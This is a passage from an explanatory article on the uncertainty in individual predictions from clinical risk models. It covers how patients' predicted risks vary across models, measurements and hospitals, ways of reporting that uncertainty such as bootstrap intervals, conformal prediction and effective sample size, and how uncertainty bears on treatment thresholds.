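Patient 195 had a predicted risk of 1.1% under plain logistic regression, 1.2% under the neural network, 2.8% under ridge regression, 0% under the random forest and 10% under the support vector machine. The study used a threshold of 2%, so the recommendation for this patient depended on the model. Predictions for patient 1142 ranged from 3% to 37%, but all were above the threshold.

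The comparison between plain logistic regression and ridge regression is the most informative, because the two methods are so similar. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights, which pulls predictions towards the average risk, 19% in this study. According to the study's classification results, plain logistic regression gave about a quarter of the patients a risk below 2%, and ridge regression gave none of them a risk that low. The researchers had tuned the models to maximise the C statistic, which depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Ridge regression could therefore raise all the lowest risks above 2% without reducing its C statistic.

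The neural network is harder to accept as an equally good alternative. It gave nearly two-thirds of the patients a predicted risk below 2%, yet about 5% of that group had a clot. Its calibration therefore can't have been good at the very low risks that mattered for this decision, although Yusufujiang and colleagues describe it as good across the range. They also tested all five models on the patients used to build them, which tends to make models look better than they are. The random forest and support vector machine were visibly miscalibrated, so part of the disagreement between the models comes from errors that a calibration check would have found.

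Yusufujiang and colleagues cite a similar comparison for heart disease. Patients with a risk of 9.5% to 10.5% under QRISK3, an established British calculator, had risks of 2.9% to 9.2% under a random forest and 2.4% to 7.2% under a neural network. Both newer models gave these patients lower risks than QRISK3 did, so QRISK3, the newer models, or both must have been miscalibrated for them. Comparing the predictions with observed events could show which.

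A patient's prediction can also depend on less visible choices, such as the measure used to tune the model. Developers try different settings and keep those that score best on that measure. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* changed the measure and found that individual predictions then differed strongly for many models. In most cases, the resulting classifications agreed for more than 70% of patients.

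A manufacturer can make such changes after a hospital has bought the product. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a commercial program, Transpara, on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening mammograms. The program scores each examination from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning a high risk of cancer. The newer version was better overall, giving the top score to 689 of 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 642 for the older version.

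Among the 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, the update raised 23 to the top score and removed 24 from it. The total with the top score went from 90 under the old version to 89 under the new. A hospital that checked only the totals would have missed that nearly a quarter of these women had gained or lost the top score.

### Measurement of the inputs

A fixed model can give the same patient different risks if the measurements change. In *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions of AI‐Based Atrial Fibrillation Risk*, Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026) tested a program built into a commercial electrocardiogram (ECG) machine. It analyses a ten-second recording of a normal heartbeat and rates, on a four-level scale from low to high, the risk that the patient has episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm.

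The researchers compared two recordings from each of 149 patients, taken within four minutes of each other. The risk level was the same for 73 patients (49%), one level different for 69 (46%) and two levels different for 7 (5%). When they ran the program again on 60 stored recordings, it gave the same level every time, so the variation came from the recordings. After they excluded patients whom the manufacturer considers unsuitable for the program, the level was still the same for only 51% of those who remained.

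The scale has only four levels, and a tiny change in the underlying score can move a patient near a boundary from one level to the next. That could explain many of the one-level changes, but it is a less convincing explanation for two-level changes.

Hamada and colleagues also moved the electrodes in 30 people and concluded that shifting those on the chest affected the result, but their evidence is weak. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Moving the chest electrodes up by one rib space gave a kappa of 0.47, the same as repeating the standard recording about 15 minutes later. Moving them down gave 0.33, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. Much of the apparent effect of moving the electrodes may be variation that would have occurred anyway.

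Repeated CT scans gave steadier results. *Repeatability of AI-based, automatic measurement of vertebral and cardiovascular imaging biomarkers* used software to measure calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease, on two scans of the same people. Of 520 people, 422 (81%) stayed in the same risk category, and almost all the others moved by one category. Agreement was poorest in the lowest category (calcium volumes below 10), where only 67 of 107 people stayed.

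*Repeatability of AI-quantified incidental findings on lung cancer screening CT scans* also found high repeatability for calcium, emphysema and several other measurements, even on older scanners. It explains that small values can look unstable because even a slight change is a large percentage of them. For example, a change from 3 to 9 cubic millimetres of calcium is an increase of 200%. That person would still be in the lowest category used in the other CT study, but a smaller change, from 9 to 11, would move someone out of it. The doctor should therefore ask how far a measurement is from the nearest category boundary, because the percentage change doesn't show this.

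A doctor can check how much the prediction varies between ECGs by recording a second one, which takes minutes. Checking how much it would vary with a different training sample requires the developer's data.

### The hospital and the period

Barreñada and colleagues trained models on data from patients in Leuven, Rome and Malmö in Sweden, and applied every model to the same 100 women from Leuven. The mix of patients differed between hospitals. About 23% of the tumours were malignant in Malmö, 37% in Leuven and 50% in Rome. CA125 results were missing for 18% of patients in Malmö and 53% in Rome.

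With logistic regression and 10,000 training patients, the risks from the three hospitals' models differed by an average of 11 percentage points. On average, 8% of models disagreed with the majority. With three models, the dissenting share for any woman is either zero or one-third, so an average of 8% means that one hospital's model disagreed with the other two for about a quarter of the women. The average disagreement was the same with 400 training patients, so collecting more data from each hospital did not reduce it.

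For a woman in Leuven, a model built on Leuven's own patients should describe her risk better than the other models. A hospital with enough data on its own patients can check or adjust a model built elsewhere, but many hospitals don't have enough and have to rely on an outside model.

Referral habits and treatments also change over time, which raises the same problem. The Leuven patients had surgery between 1999 and 2015, but the experiment did not compare earlier patients with later ones, so it can't show how much a model's age matters.

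### All the sources together

Barreñada and colleagues then combined the 33 ways of building the model, the 6 ways of defining tumour size and handling missing CA125 results, and the 3 hospitals, which made 594 combinations. They trained each combination once on each of 100 samples. This produced 59,400 models for each sample size, and every model predicted a risk for each woman in the test group.

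| What varied | Average 95% range, 400 patients | Average 95% range, 10,000 patients | Models disagreeing with the majority, 400 patients | Models disagreeing with the majority, 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample | 22 points | 4 points | 6% | 1% |
| Modelling choices | 22 points | 18 points | 6% | 5% |
| Measurement and missing data | 11 points | 9 points | 5% | 4% |
| Hospital | 15 points | 11 points | 8% | 8% |
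| Everything | 46 points | 39 points | 12% | 11% |

(All rows except those for modelling choices and everything use logistic regression.)

Sampling variation almost disappeared with 10,000 patients, but the total range hardly changed. An interval that measured only sampling variation would have been about 4 points wide for the average woman, a tenth of the total range. The total range is also wider than any single row suggests, because it includes combinations such as a random forest trained on patients from Rome. The figures for 2,000 and 10,000 patients come from synthetic data. The researchers could repeat the 400-patient experiment on real patients, and the average range was again 46 points.

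A careful hospital would have rejected some of the models that the 594 combinations produced. Some used practices that the paper itself discourages, such as reducing a measurement like age to "above or below the median". One method filled in missing CA125 results with a typical value for patients with the same outcome, but a doctor can't know the outcome when making a prediction. The C statistic averaged 0.93 but ranged from 0.83 to 0.98 across models, and at the 10% threshold the worst models were less useful than operating on everyone.

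Removing the tree-based models gives a more cautious estimate. Among the 27 versions of logistic regression, the average range was 11 points with 10,000 patients, and 4% of models disagreed with the majority. That range is still more than twice the range from sampling alone. But the experiment leaves out a source of variation, because all the models used the same six predictors and real developers would often choose different ones.

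The range of predictions varied far more from woman to woman than the averages suggest. With 10,000 training patients, the 95% range was about 6 points for the woman with the most stable prediction and 98 for the woman with the least stable. The models all made the same recommendation for some women but split almost evenly between operating and not operating for others.

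## How can a model report its uncertainty about a patient?

A doctor who uses a single model can't see what other models would have predicted. Developers can supply some of that information by giving the model a second output, such as an interval, a count of similar patients or a warning that the patient is unusual. These outputs measure different things, and none covers every source of variation.

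### Refitting the model

The bootstrap can produce an interval for each new patient if the developers save the refitted models, say 1,000 of them, along with the main one. When a doctor enters the patient's measurements, the software runs all 1,000 and sorts the resulting risks. The middle 95% form the uncertainty interval. Riley and colleagues point out that this works for any type of model and can include automated steps such as choosing predictors. Few developers publish the refitted models, so a hospital that has only the final formula can't reconstruct the interval.

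Logistic regression allows a shortcut because fitting the model also estimates how uncertain each weight is, which gives a standard error (SE) for the patient's score s. The interval for the score is s ± 1.96 × SE, and the logistic formula converts both ends into risks. The interval that CRASH gives the 54-year-old with a brain injury, 47.7% to 69.3%, corresponds to a score of 0.36 with a standard error of 0.23.

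Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, show what determines the standard error:

SE² = xᵀ I⁻¹ x / n

Here x is the list of the patient's measurements, n is the number of training patients, and I is a matrix describing how much information an average patient provides about the weights. Quadrupling n halves the standard error. For a given n, the standard error is larger for patients with unusual combinations of measurements. The researchers applied the formula to a model of acute kidney injury trained on 795 patients. The expected 95% intervals were 17 percentage points wide on average, and the widest was 76 points. The calculation assumes that the regression has the right form.

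### Bayesian posteriors

A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each possible risk was before the data came in. It multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed data under each risk, then rescales the result to get the posterior. The range containing the middle 95% of the posterior is the uncertainty interval.

The hospital described earlier has 20 matching records, ten of them with the event. If its developers start by treating every risk from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the posterior is centred on 50%, with an interval from about 30% to 70%. They could instead start with an older study from another hospital, in which 8 of 80 similar patients had the event, and give those patients the same weight as their own. The combined data would then have 18 events in 100 patients, so the posterior would be centred on 18%, with an interval from about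 11% to 26%. This interval is much narrower, but if the other hospital's patients were healthier, it is too low.

In a regression, the software does the same calculation by drawing thousands of plausible sets of weights and calculating the patient's risk under each. Riley and colleagues describe such a model, which estimated the risk that patients starting chemotherapy would need acute care. Its developers suggested getting more information about patients whose uncertainty interval included the 20% threshold.

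Full Bayesian calculations become impractical for neural networks with very many weights, as *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* explains. Developers therefore use approximations.

### Ensembles of networks

In *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026) compared three approximations in patients receiving radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. Their networks used scans and clinical data to predict side effects, survival and tumour control.

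A deep ensemble is a group of networks that differ only in their random starting weights. The researchers trained ten networks on the same patients, then used the average of their outputs as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty. The spread reflects variation due to the starting weights, but not variation due to which patients were in the training sample.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. The software runs it repeatedly, 50 times in this study, and randomly switches off some of its units each time. The spread of the predictions depends partly on the proportion of units it switches off. MacRae and colleagues chose the proportion that gave the best discrimination, which doesn't guarantee a realistic spread.

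Test-time augmentation changes the input rather than the network. The researchers made 50 altered copies of each patient's scans, for example by rotating them, and compared the predictions. This can imitate variation in measurement only if the alterations resemble real differences between scans. For the model of swallowing problems, averaging the predictions over the altered copies reduced the C statistic from 0.88 to 0.80.

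### Effective sample size

An interval can be hard to interpret, so Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, convert it into a number of patients. They ask how many people exactly like this patient the developers would have had to observe to estimate the risk equally precisely. If the predicted risk is p, the answer is

N* = p(1 − p) / variance of the predicted risk

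The numerator is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with risk p. The denominator is the squared standard error of the predicted risk, which comes from the bootstrap models or, for logistic regression, from a formula. The CRASH interval implies a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points for the 54-year-old's risk, so N* is 0.59 × 0.41 / 0.055², or about 80. Although the trial enrolled 10,008 people, his prediction is about as precise as an estimate based on the outcomes of 80 patients like him.

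Thomassen and colleagues trained five types of model on 23,034 American patients from the GUSTO-I heart attack trial. In patients from other countries, all five had C statistics of 0.82 or 0.83. Their median effective sample sizes were very different:

| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 |
| Elastic net (a penalised regression) | 1,930 | 59 |
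| XGBoost (a combination of decision trees) | 353 | 3 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 |

For a patient with a predicted risk of 7%, refitting the model typically shifts the risk by about half a percentage point with an effective sample size of 2,532, and by 13 points with an effective sample size of 4. A low effective sample size usually means that the patient's measurements were rare in the training data.

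Estimates of a prediction's uncertainty depend on how developers run the bootstrap. In simulations, resampling patients gave estimates that were much too high for random forests and too low for neural networks. Keeping the same patients and generating new outcomes from the fitted model was more accurate. Neither method accounts for choices another developer might have made, such as using a different type of model.

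A high effective sample size can also come from a rigid model instead of a lot of evidence. Logistic regression uses everyone in the training data to estimate each weight, so people quite unlike the patient help narrow the interval. This is useful if the formula is right. A model that ignored the data and gave everyone a risk of 7% would never change when refitted, so its effective sample size would be infinite.

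### Stable and wrong

All the signals so far describe how much the prediction might have differed. They don't show how far it is from the truth, because refitting a model repeats any error that its versions share. If the training hospital missed half the cases of a disease, a thousand bootstrap models will give similar risks that are about half what they should be.

Finding such errors requires patients whose outcomes are known. Riley and colleagues present a check of a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. Among new patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the actual risk was probably between 25% and 45%. The whole interval is above the prediction, so the model may underestimate the risk for these women, although chance could also explain the gap. Refitting the model on its original data would not have revealed the gap.

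This check groups women only by their predicted risk, so two women with a predicted risk of 20% get the same corrected range, even if one is 35 and the other 80. Splitting each group by age would help, but the smaller groups would make the ranges wider.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a fitted model's past errors to decide which outcomes remain plausible for a new patient. Its output is a set of outcomes, not a range of risks. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, describe the most common version, which works as follows:

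1. Train the model on one group of patients.
2. Take a separate group of n calibration patients whose outcomes are known. Give each a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position k, where k is (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, for 90% coverage. This score is the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, calculate the score that each possible outcome would produce, and keep every outcome whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

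Suppose there are 19 calibration patients, so k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The two highest scores are 0.85 and 0.70, from patients who had the disease and whose predicted risks were 15% and 30%. The score in position 18 is the second highest, 0.70. For a new patient, "disease" stays in the set if the predicted risk is at least 30%, and "no disease" stays if it is at most 70%.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration patients, their score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when all the scores are ranked. In 18 of those positions, it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the true outcome with a probability of 18/20, or 90%. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will often leave both outcomes in the set.

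### Why 90% coverage is not a promise to one patient

The 90% is an average over patients. If the predicted risks in the example are calibrated, coverage at each level of risk is easy to work out:

| Predicted risk | Outcomes in the set | Patients at this risk whose set is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No disease | 95% |
| 29% | No disease | 71% |
| 45% | Both | 100% |
| 80% | Disease | 80% |

A method with 90% coverage gives the answer "no disease" for a patient with a risk of 29%, even though 29 in 100 such patients have the disease. The answer also does not take into account the treatment threshold. For an ovarian tumour, surgery becomes worthwhile at a risk of 5.9%, and a risk of 29% is almost five times that.

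Coverage can also meet its target on average but fall short for a subgroup. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives the example of a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. If coverage is 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients, the average is still just over 90%. In the paper's test on images of seven skin conditions, prediction sets for ordinary moles contained the right answer more often than the target rate, and sets for melanoma less often.

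Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* that no method can guarantee useful 90% coverage for every individual without further assumptions about the data. A hospital can calibrate separately for each subgroup, but small subgroups may have too few patients to reach the coverage it wants. With four calibration patients, even setting the cutoff at the highest score gives only 4/5, or 80%, coverage. Reaching 90% takes at least nine patients, and reaching 95% takes at least 19. With fewer, the strict method has to include every possible outcome in its prediction set, which is useless to a doctor.

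Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, found both problems in Alzheimer's disease forecasts that gave ranges for brain measurements and cognitive scores up to four years ahead. With a target of 90%, calibrating on everyone gave 83% coverage for patients with more severe dementia, though this group had only 40 follow-up visits. For patients with two copies of a high-risk gene variant, calibrating on everyone met a 95% target, but calibrating on the subgroup alone gave 58% coverage. The researchers used the highest available score where the strict method would have given an infinitely wide range. The subgroup's coverage rose to 93% when they pooled more calibration data and kept its range at least as wide as the general one.

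The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration groups, but a hospital normally calibrates only once. With ten calibration patients and a 90% target, the cut-off is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% if all ten come from the lowest 85% of scores in the population, and the probability of that is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Kladny and colleagues tested this on images of bowel tissue, and 19% of their ten-image calibrations had coverage below 85%. With 200 images, none did.

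Finally, the guarantee fails if the new patients differ from the calibration patients. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a model to find cancer in tissue images from three hospitals and applied it to two others, where coverage fell below the target. Coverage also fell when they kept the original hospitals but changed the proportion of images with cancer. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored coverage.

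### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some programs check whether a patient resembles the training patients. A simple detector stores the training patients' measurements, finds those closest to the new patient's, and warns if even those are far away. For images, it compares the lists of numbers a neural network produces in its inner layers, because comparing individual pixels is a poor measure of similarity.

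A model can predict well for an unfamiliar patient and badly for a familiar one. If CRASH had a detector for unfamiliar patients, it would not flag a sedated patient recorded with a coma score of 3, because many training patients had that score and sedation isn't one of the model's inputs.

Researchers often test an uncertainty signal with a version of the C statistic, the probability that the signal rates a randomly chosen correct prediction as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) used this measure on everyday photographs with added noise. For one classifier, a nearest-neighbour detector of unfamiliar images scored 0.65, while the classifier's own highest probability scored 0.85. This result may not hold for patients, but it is a reason to test warnings of unfamiliarity separately from warnings of error. A hospital may still want such a detector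 to catch a scan from a new machine or of the wrong body part.

### Sources each signal covers

| Signal | What it covers | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap interval | Training sample, and any automated choices repeated in each refit | Other developers' choices, differences between hospitals |
| Bayesian interval | Training sample, given the prior and the model | A wrong prior or model, differences between hospitals |
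| Deep ensemble | Random seeds | Training sample, modelling choices, differences between hospitals |
| Test-time augmentation | Changes to the input that developers thought of | Everything about how they built the model |
| Effective sample size | The same as the bootstrap or formula behind it | The same as the bootstrap or formula behind it |
| Conformal set | The fixed model's errors in the calibration patients | Errors concentrated in one subgroup, or at a new hospital |
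| Unfamiliar-input detector | Unusual recorded measurements | Unrecorded differences, and errors in familiar patients |

Developers can extend the first three by refitting the model with other methods or on data from other hospitals, as Barreñada and colleagues did for ovarian tumours. They need data from several hospitals and have to judge which alternative models are good enough to include.

### Entropy and the treatment threshold

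Many programs reduce uncertainty to a single number called entropy. For a predicted risk p,

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy depends only on the predicted risk. It is 0 when the risk is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 when the risk is 50%. A 50% risk based on 20 records therefore has the same entropy as a 50% risk based on 10,000.

Entropy also doesn't depend on the treatment threshold. Suppose a program selects women with ovarian tumours for review when the entropy of their prediction is above 0.8. It will select women with risks between about 24% and 76%, all far above the 5.9% threshold for surgery. A predicted risk of 6% has an entropy of only 0.33, so the program will treat it as fairly certain, even though a slightly different model could easily put the woman below the threshold.

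With an ensemble, developers can separate disagreement between the networks from uncertainty about the outcome. They calculate the entropy of the average risk and subtract the average entropy of the networks' individual risks. If ten networks all predict 50%, the difference is 0. If five predict 10% and five predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the difference is 0.53. This difference, called mutual information, also does not depend on the threshold. It was the least stable measure that MacRae and colleagues tested, because it is often a small difference between two estimated numbers.

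A doctor can compare an interval directly with the treatment threshold. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (Li and Engelhard, 2026) sets out a rule that recommends treatment if the whole interval is above the threshold, recommends against it if the whole interval is below, and withholds a recommendation if the threshold falls inside. The rule would withhold a recommendation for the woman at 6% if her interval ran from 4% to 9%, but would recommend treatment for a woman at 50% with an interval from 30% to 70%. The rule depends on the interval being accurate, and Li and Engelhard note that nobody can check directly whether an interval contains a patient's true risk, because doctors observe only the outcome.

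### Do the signals find the patients the model gets wrong?

Most tests of uncertainty signals count a prediction as wrong if the predicted risk is above some cut-off and the event doesn't happen, or below it and the event does. If a patient with a well-supported risk of 40% has the event, the prediction counts as an error at a cut-off of 50%, even though the estimate may be correct. A signal can score well just by picking out patients with risks near the cut-off.

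MacRae and colleagues tested a model that predicts swallowing problems on 241 patients. At a cut-off of 50%, it was right about 80% of the time. In their most encouraging result, accuracy rose above 90% after they removed the half of patients with the most uncertain predictions under deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout. But only 22% of all patients had swallowing problems, so predicting "no problem" for everyone would have been right about 78% of the time. The patients who remained probably had mostly very low risks, and a model without any uncertainty method could have identified them too. In most of the models, more training data did not lower the uncertainty scores, and entropy rose slightly in some, so the scores probably did not measure a shortage of data.

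Other studies also found that the signals catch only some errors. In *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, 60% of the wrong predictions were in the high-uncertainty group, so a doctor who reviewed only that group would have missed the other 40%.

More elaborate methods of estimating uncertainty may add little to a network's own probabilities. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tested networks that outline brain tumours on scans. A single network detected errors with a C statistic between 0.86 and 0.88. In a smaller set of 271 patients, averaging three networks improved the C statistic by only 0.004 to 0.009. The review *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* prefers deep ensembles, but finds that an ordinary network's probabilities are often quite good estimates of uncertainty.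 It recommends comparing any more elaborate method with these probabilities.

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) reported a more negative result with entropy. The study used intensive-care records and chest X-rays to predict 25 conditions, then withheld the predictions with the highest entropy. The main model's C statistic fell from 0.74 for all patients to 0.71 for the patients who remained, averaged over different rates of withholding.

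They attribute the failure to severe miscalibration in patients who have the condition, but their measure of this is misleading. For one condition, the model based on health records had a calibration error below 1 percentage point overall, but 88 points in patients with the condition and 8 points in those without. A perfectly calibrated model would show a similar pattern. If it gives 100 patients a risk of 10% and ten of them have the condition, the error measured in those ten alone is 90 points.

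A simpler explanation is that entropy rises with risk when a condition is rare. Few predicted risks then exceed 50%, so the patients with the highest risks also have the highest entropies. Withholding their predictions removes many of the patients who have the condition and leaves a low-risk group that is harder to rank. Giving patients with the condition more weight during training raised the average C statistic after withholding to 0.76, but more than doubled the overall calibration error. The worse calibration outweighs the better ranking if doctors compare the predicted risks with a treatment threshold.

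For the largest of these tests, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American centre. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) examines 303,768 decisions by each network, including decisions on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the abnormalities the networks reported were false alarms.

The best single signal was usually the distance between the network's score and its cut-off, which requires no refitting. This distance scored between 0.65 and 0.69 at separating true findings from false alarms in five of the six combinations of network and site. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of one network's findings furthest above the cut-off reduced the proportion of false alarms from 57% to 42%. Heatmaps that highlight the parts of an X-ray behind each finding added almost nothing to error detection,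 and made it worse for that network in Hanoi.

The cut-offs transferred badly between sites. At the original centre, one network detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs. At Stanford it detected fewer than 1%, although it still ranked patients with the condition well above most of those without it. Comparing its findings with radiologists' labels for Stanford's patients exposed the problem. Checking how stable its predictions were would not have exposed it, because the network and the cut-off were the same at both sites.

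## When does uncertainty change the best action?

Suppose the treatment threshold is 5% and two patients each have an estimated risk of 4.8%. One estimate is firm, but the other patient, Maria, could have a risk as low as 2% or as high as 9%. If her doctor has to act now and wants the best result on average, both patients should get the same treatment, and the uncertainty about Maria's risk is not a reason to depart from the model's advice.

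### Why only the mean matters

Treating a patient with risk p gains (B + H)(p − t) on average, which is a straight line when plotted against p. If p itself is uncertain, the doctor can calculate the gain at each possible risk, multiply it by the probability of that risk and add up the results. On a straight line, the total always equals the gain at the mean risk:

expected gain from treating = (B + H)(mean risk − t)

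Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) make this argument for prediction models in *Progression to the mean*. They conclude that a doctor should treat whenever the mean of the patient's uncertainty distribution reaches the threshold, however wide the distribution is.

If H is 1 and B is 19, the threshold is 5%. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Maria's risk is 2% and a 40% chance that it is 9%, for a mean of 4.8%. Treating her loses 0.6 on average if her risk is 2% and gains 0.8 if it is 9%, so the weighted total is −0.36 + 0.32 = −0.04. Treating the patient with a firm risk of 4.8% gives the same result, 20 × (0.048 − 0.05) = −0.04, because both patients have a 4.8% chance of having the disease.

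### What the argument assumes

The line is straight only if B and H stay the same whatever the patient's risk turns out to be. Djulbegovic and colleagues also consider cases in which probabilities and values depend on each other. The mean is still enough for a drug that prevents a fixed share of events, like the anticoagulant in their example, because its benefit still rises in a straight line with the risk. The mean is not enough if whatever raises the risk also changes how well treatment works. Suppose a risk of 9% would mean that Maria has a fast-growing form of the disease, with a B of 25, and a risk of 2% would mean a slow form, with a B of 15. Her average B is still 19 and her mean risk is still 4.8%, but treatment now gains 0.13 on average, so her doctor should treat her.

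The argument also assumes that the doctor wants the highest average value. According to *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a decision-maker with this aim needs only the probabilities of the possible states, while a risk-averse one needs the uncertainty in another form. This objection is weaker for a single patient, because someone who dreads a missed cancer already has a larger B and so a lower threshold. Once B reflects that fear, a wide range is no further reason to treat, unless the patient also dislikes not knowing the odds.

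A health service has a better reason to care about the width, because an error in a model affects many patients at once. If 1,000 patients each have a firm risk of 4.8%, about 48 will have the disease, and the total will rarely be below 35 or above 61. If they all share Maria's uncertain risk, the average is the same, but the total will be around 20 or around 90. A hospital with room for 60 patients with the disease would rarely run out of space in the first case, but could be about 30 places short in the second.

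The width matters, too, as soon as the doctor can wait or order a test, because a wide range leaves more to learn.

The weakest assumption is that the doctor has the right distribution. In Barreñada and colleagues' ovarian tumour experiment, most of the variation with large samples came from sources other than the training sample. A mean calculated from resampling alone leaves out the predictions of other reasonable models, and including them could shift the mean. Averaging also can't remove an error that every model shares.

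### When the mean itself moves

Uncertainty can reverse a decision if accounting for it changes the estimate. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. A fitted logistic regression puts his risk at 5.1%, so he would have the biopsy. The researchers then used the bootstrap to obtain a distribution of his risk, with a mean of 4.7% and a median of 4.3%. The mean is below his 5% threshold, so on that estimate he is better off without the biopsy.

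The fitted risk comes from a single set of weights, whereas the mean averages the risks from many plausible sets. The two differ because the formula that turns a score into a risk is curved. If a score corresponds to a risk of 5%, but the true score is equally likely to be one unit higher or lower, the two possible risks are 12.5% and 1.9%, and their mean is 7.2%. Sadatsafavi and Riley show that this effect raises risks below 50% and lowers those above it. The shift is small when the score is precise. For the 54-year-old with a brain injury and a CRASH estimate of 59%, it is about 0.1 percentage points.

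The curve can't explain the biopsy example, where the mean moved down, away from 50%. If the bootstrap scores had been spread evenly around the fitted score, the median would have stayed at 5.1% and the mean would have been higher. Instead, most of the bootstrap models predicted a lower risk for the man than the original model. Overfitting is one possible cause, because a model refitted to a bootstrap sample tends to make low risks too low. But the original model may have the same fault, in which case 5.1% is already too low. The standard bootstrap correction for such a bias would add the 0.4-point gap to the fitted risk instead of subtracting it. That would give 5.5%, and the man would have the biopsy.

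The example therefore shows that the choice of estimate can decide a close case, but not that 4.7% is the better estimate. It matters little here which estimate is better. At a threshold of 5%, B is 19 times H, so if his risk really is 4.7%, having the biopsy leaves him worse off by an average of 20 × 0.003 = 0.06 times H, or 6% of the harm of a needless biopsy.

There is better evidence that using the mean helps on average across many patients. Sadatsafavi and Riley repeatedly fitted models to small samples from the GUSTO-I heart attack trial and measured net benefit in the other patients. With ordinary logistic regression, 250 training patients and a 5% threshold, switching from the fitted risk to the mean helped as much as increasing the sample to 369. With 1,000 training patients, it helped as much as increasing the sample to 1,216, a proportionally smaller gain. With 250 patients and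 a 2% threshold, using the fitted risks had a lower average net benefit than treating everyone, but using the means had a higher one.

At both thresholds, the gains were smaller for methods that already make extreme predictions less extreme, so part of the benefit probably comes from correcting overfitting. Sadatsafavi and Riley assumed that the plausible scores were spread evenly around the fitted one. With ordinary logistic regression, their method would raise the biopsy patient's 5.1% rather than lowering it.

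### Flips near the threshold are frequent but cheap

The loss from choosing the wrong action is (B + H)|p − t|, where |p − t| is the distance between the patient's risk and the threshold. Decisions flip most often when this distance is small, which is also when the loss is smallest.

In work on sample size, Riley and colleagues use a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three yes-or-no predictors: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation. The model's developers suggested preventive treatment at a risk of about 6%. If the model were trained on 453 patients, the recommended minimum, people with a true risk of 6.3% would often get a prediction below that threshold. People with a true risk of 13% would get one only about 5% of the time.

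At a threshold of 6%, B is about 15.7 times H. If H is 1, the loss from wrongly withholding treatment is 0.05 at a risk of 6.3% and 1.17 at 13%. Even if half of all possible models were wrong about the people at 6.3%, the average loss would be 0.025 per person. Only about one model in 20 would be wrong about the people at 13%, but their average loss would be 0.058, more than twice as much.

More data removes the most harmful flips first. Riley and colleagues calculate that a model would need 9,126 training patients to make everyone's interval at most 10 percentage points wide. With that many, flips almost disappear for people at 13% risk but remain common at 6.3%, which they consider inevitable unless the sample is extremely large. They conclude that 453 patients would still be enough for a 6% threshold, and suggest about 1,224 if the treatment's cost or side effects raised the threshold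 to 20%.

### Expected opportunity loss

Expected opportunity loss is the average value lost by acting now instead of first learning the patient's exact risk. To calculate it, the doctor chooses the better action at the mean risk and finds the risks at which that action would be wrong. The doctor then multiplies the loss at each of those risks by the probability of that risk, and adds the results.

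We can compare Maria with a second patient, Joan, whose risk is either 4.6% or 5.1%. As before, H is 1, B is 19 and the threshold is 5%.

| | Maria | Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Possible risks | 2% (60% chance) or 9% (40% chance) | 4.6% (60% chance) or 5.1% (40% chance) |
| Mean risk | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Chance that the risk is above the threshold | 40% | 40% |
| Average loss if the doctor does not treat | 0.4 × 20 × 0.04 = 0.32 | 0.4 × 20 × 0.001 = 0.008 |
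| Average loss if the doctor treats | 0.6 × 20 × 0.03 = 0.36 | 0.6 × 20 × 0.004 = 0.048 |

Not treating is better for both women, by the same margin of 0.04. The expected opportunity loss is therefore 0.32 for Maria and 0.008 for Joan. Not knowing the exact risks does as much harm as 320 needless treatments among 1,000 patients like Maria, and as much as 8 among 1,000 like Joan.

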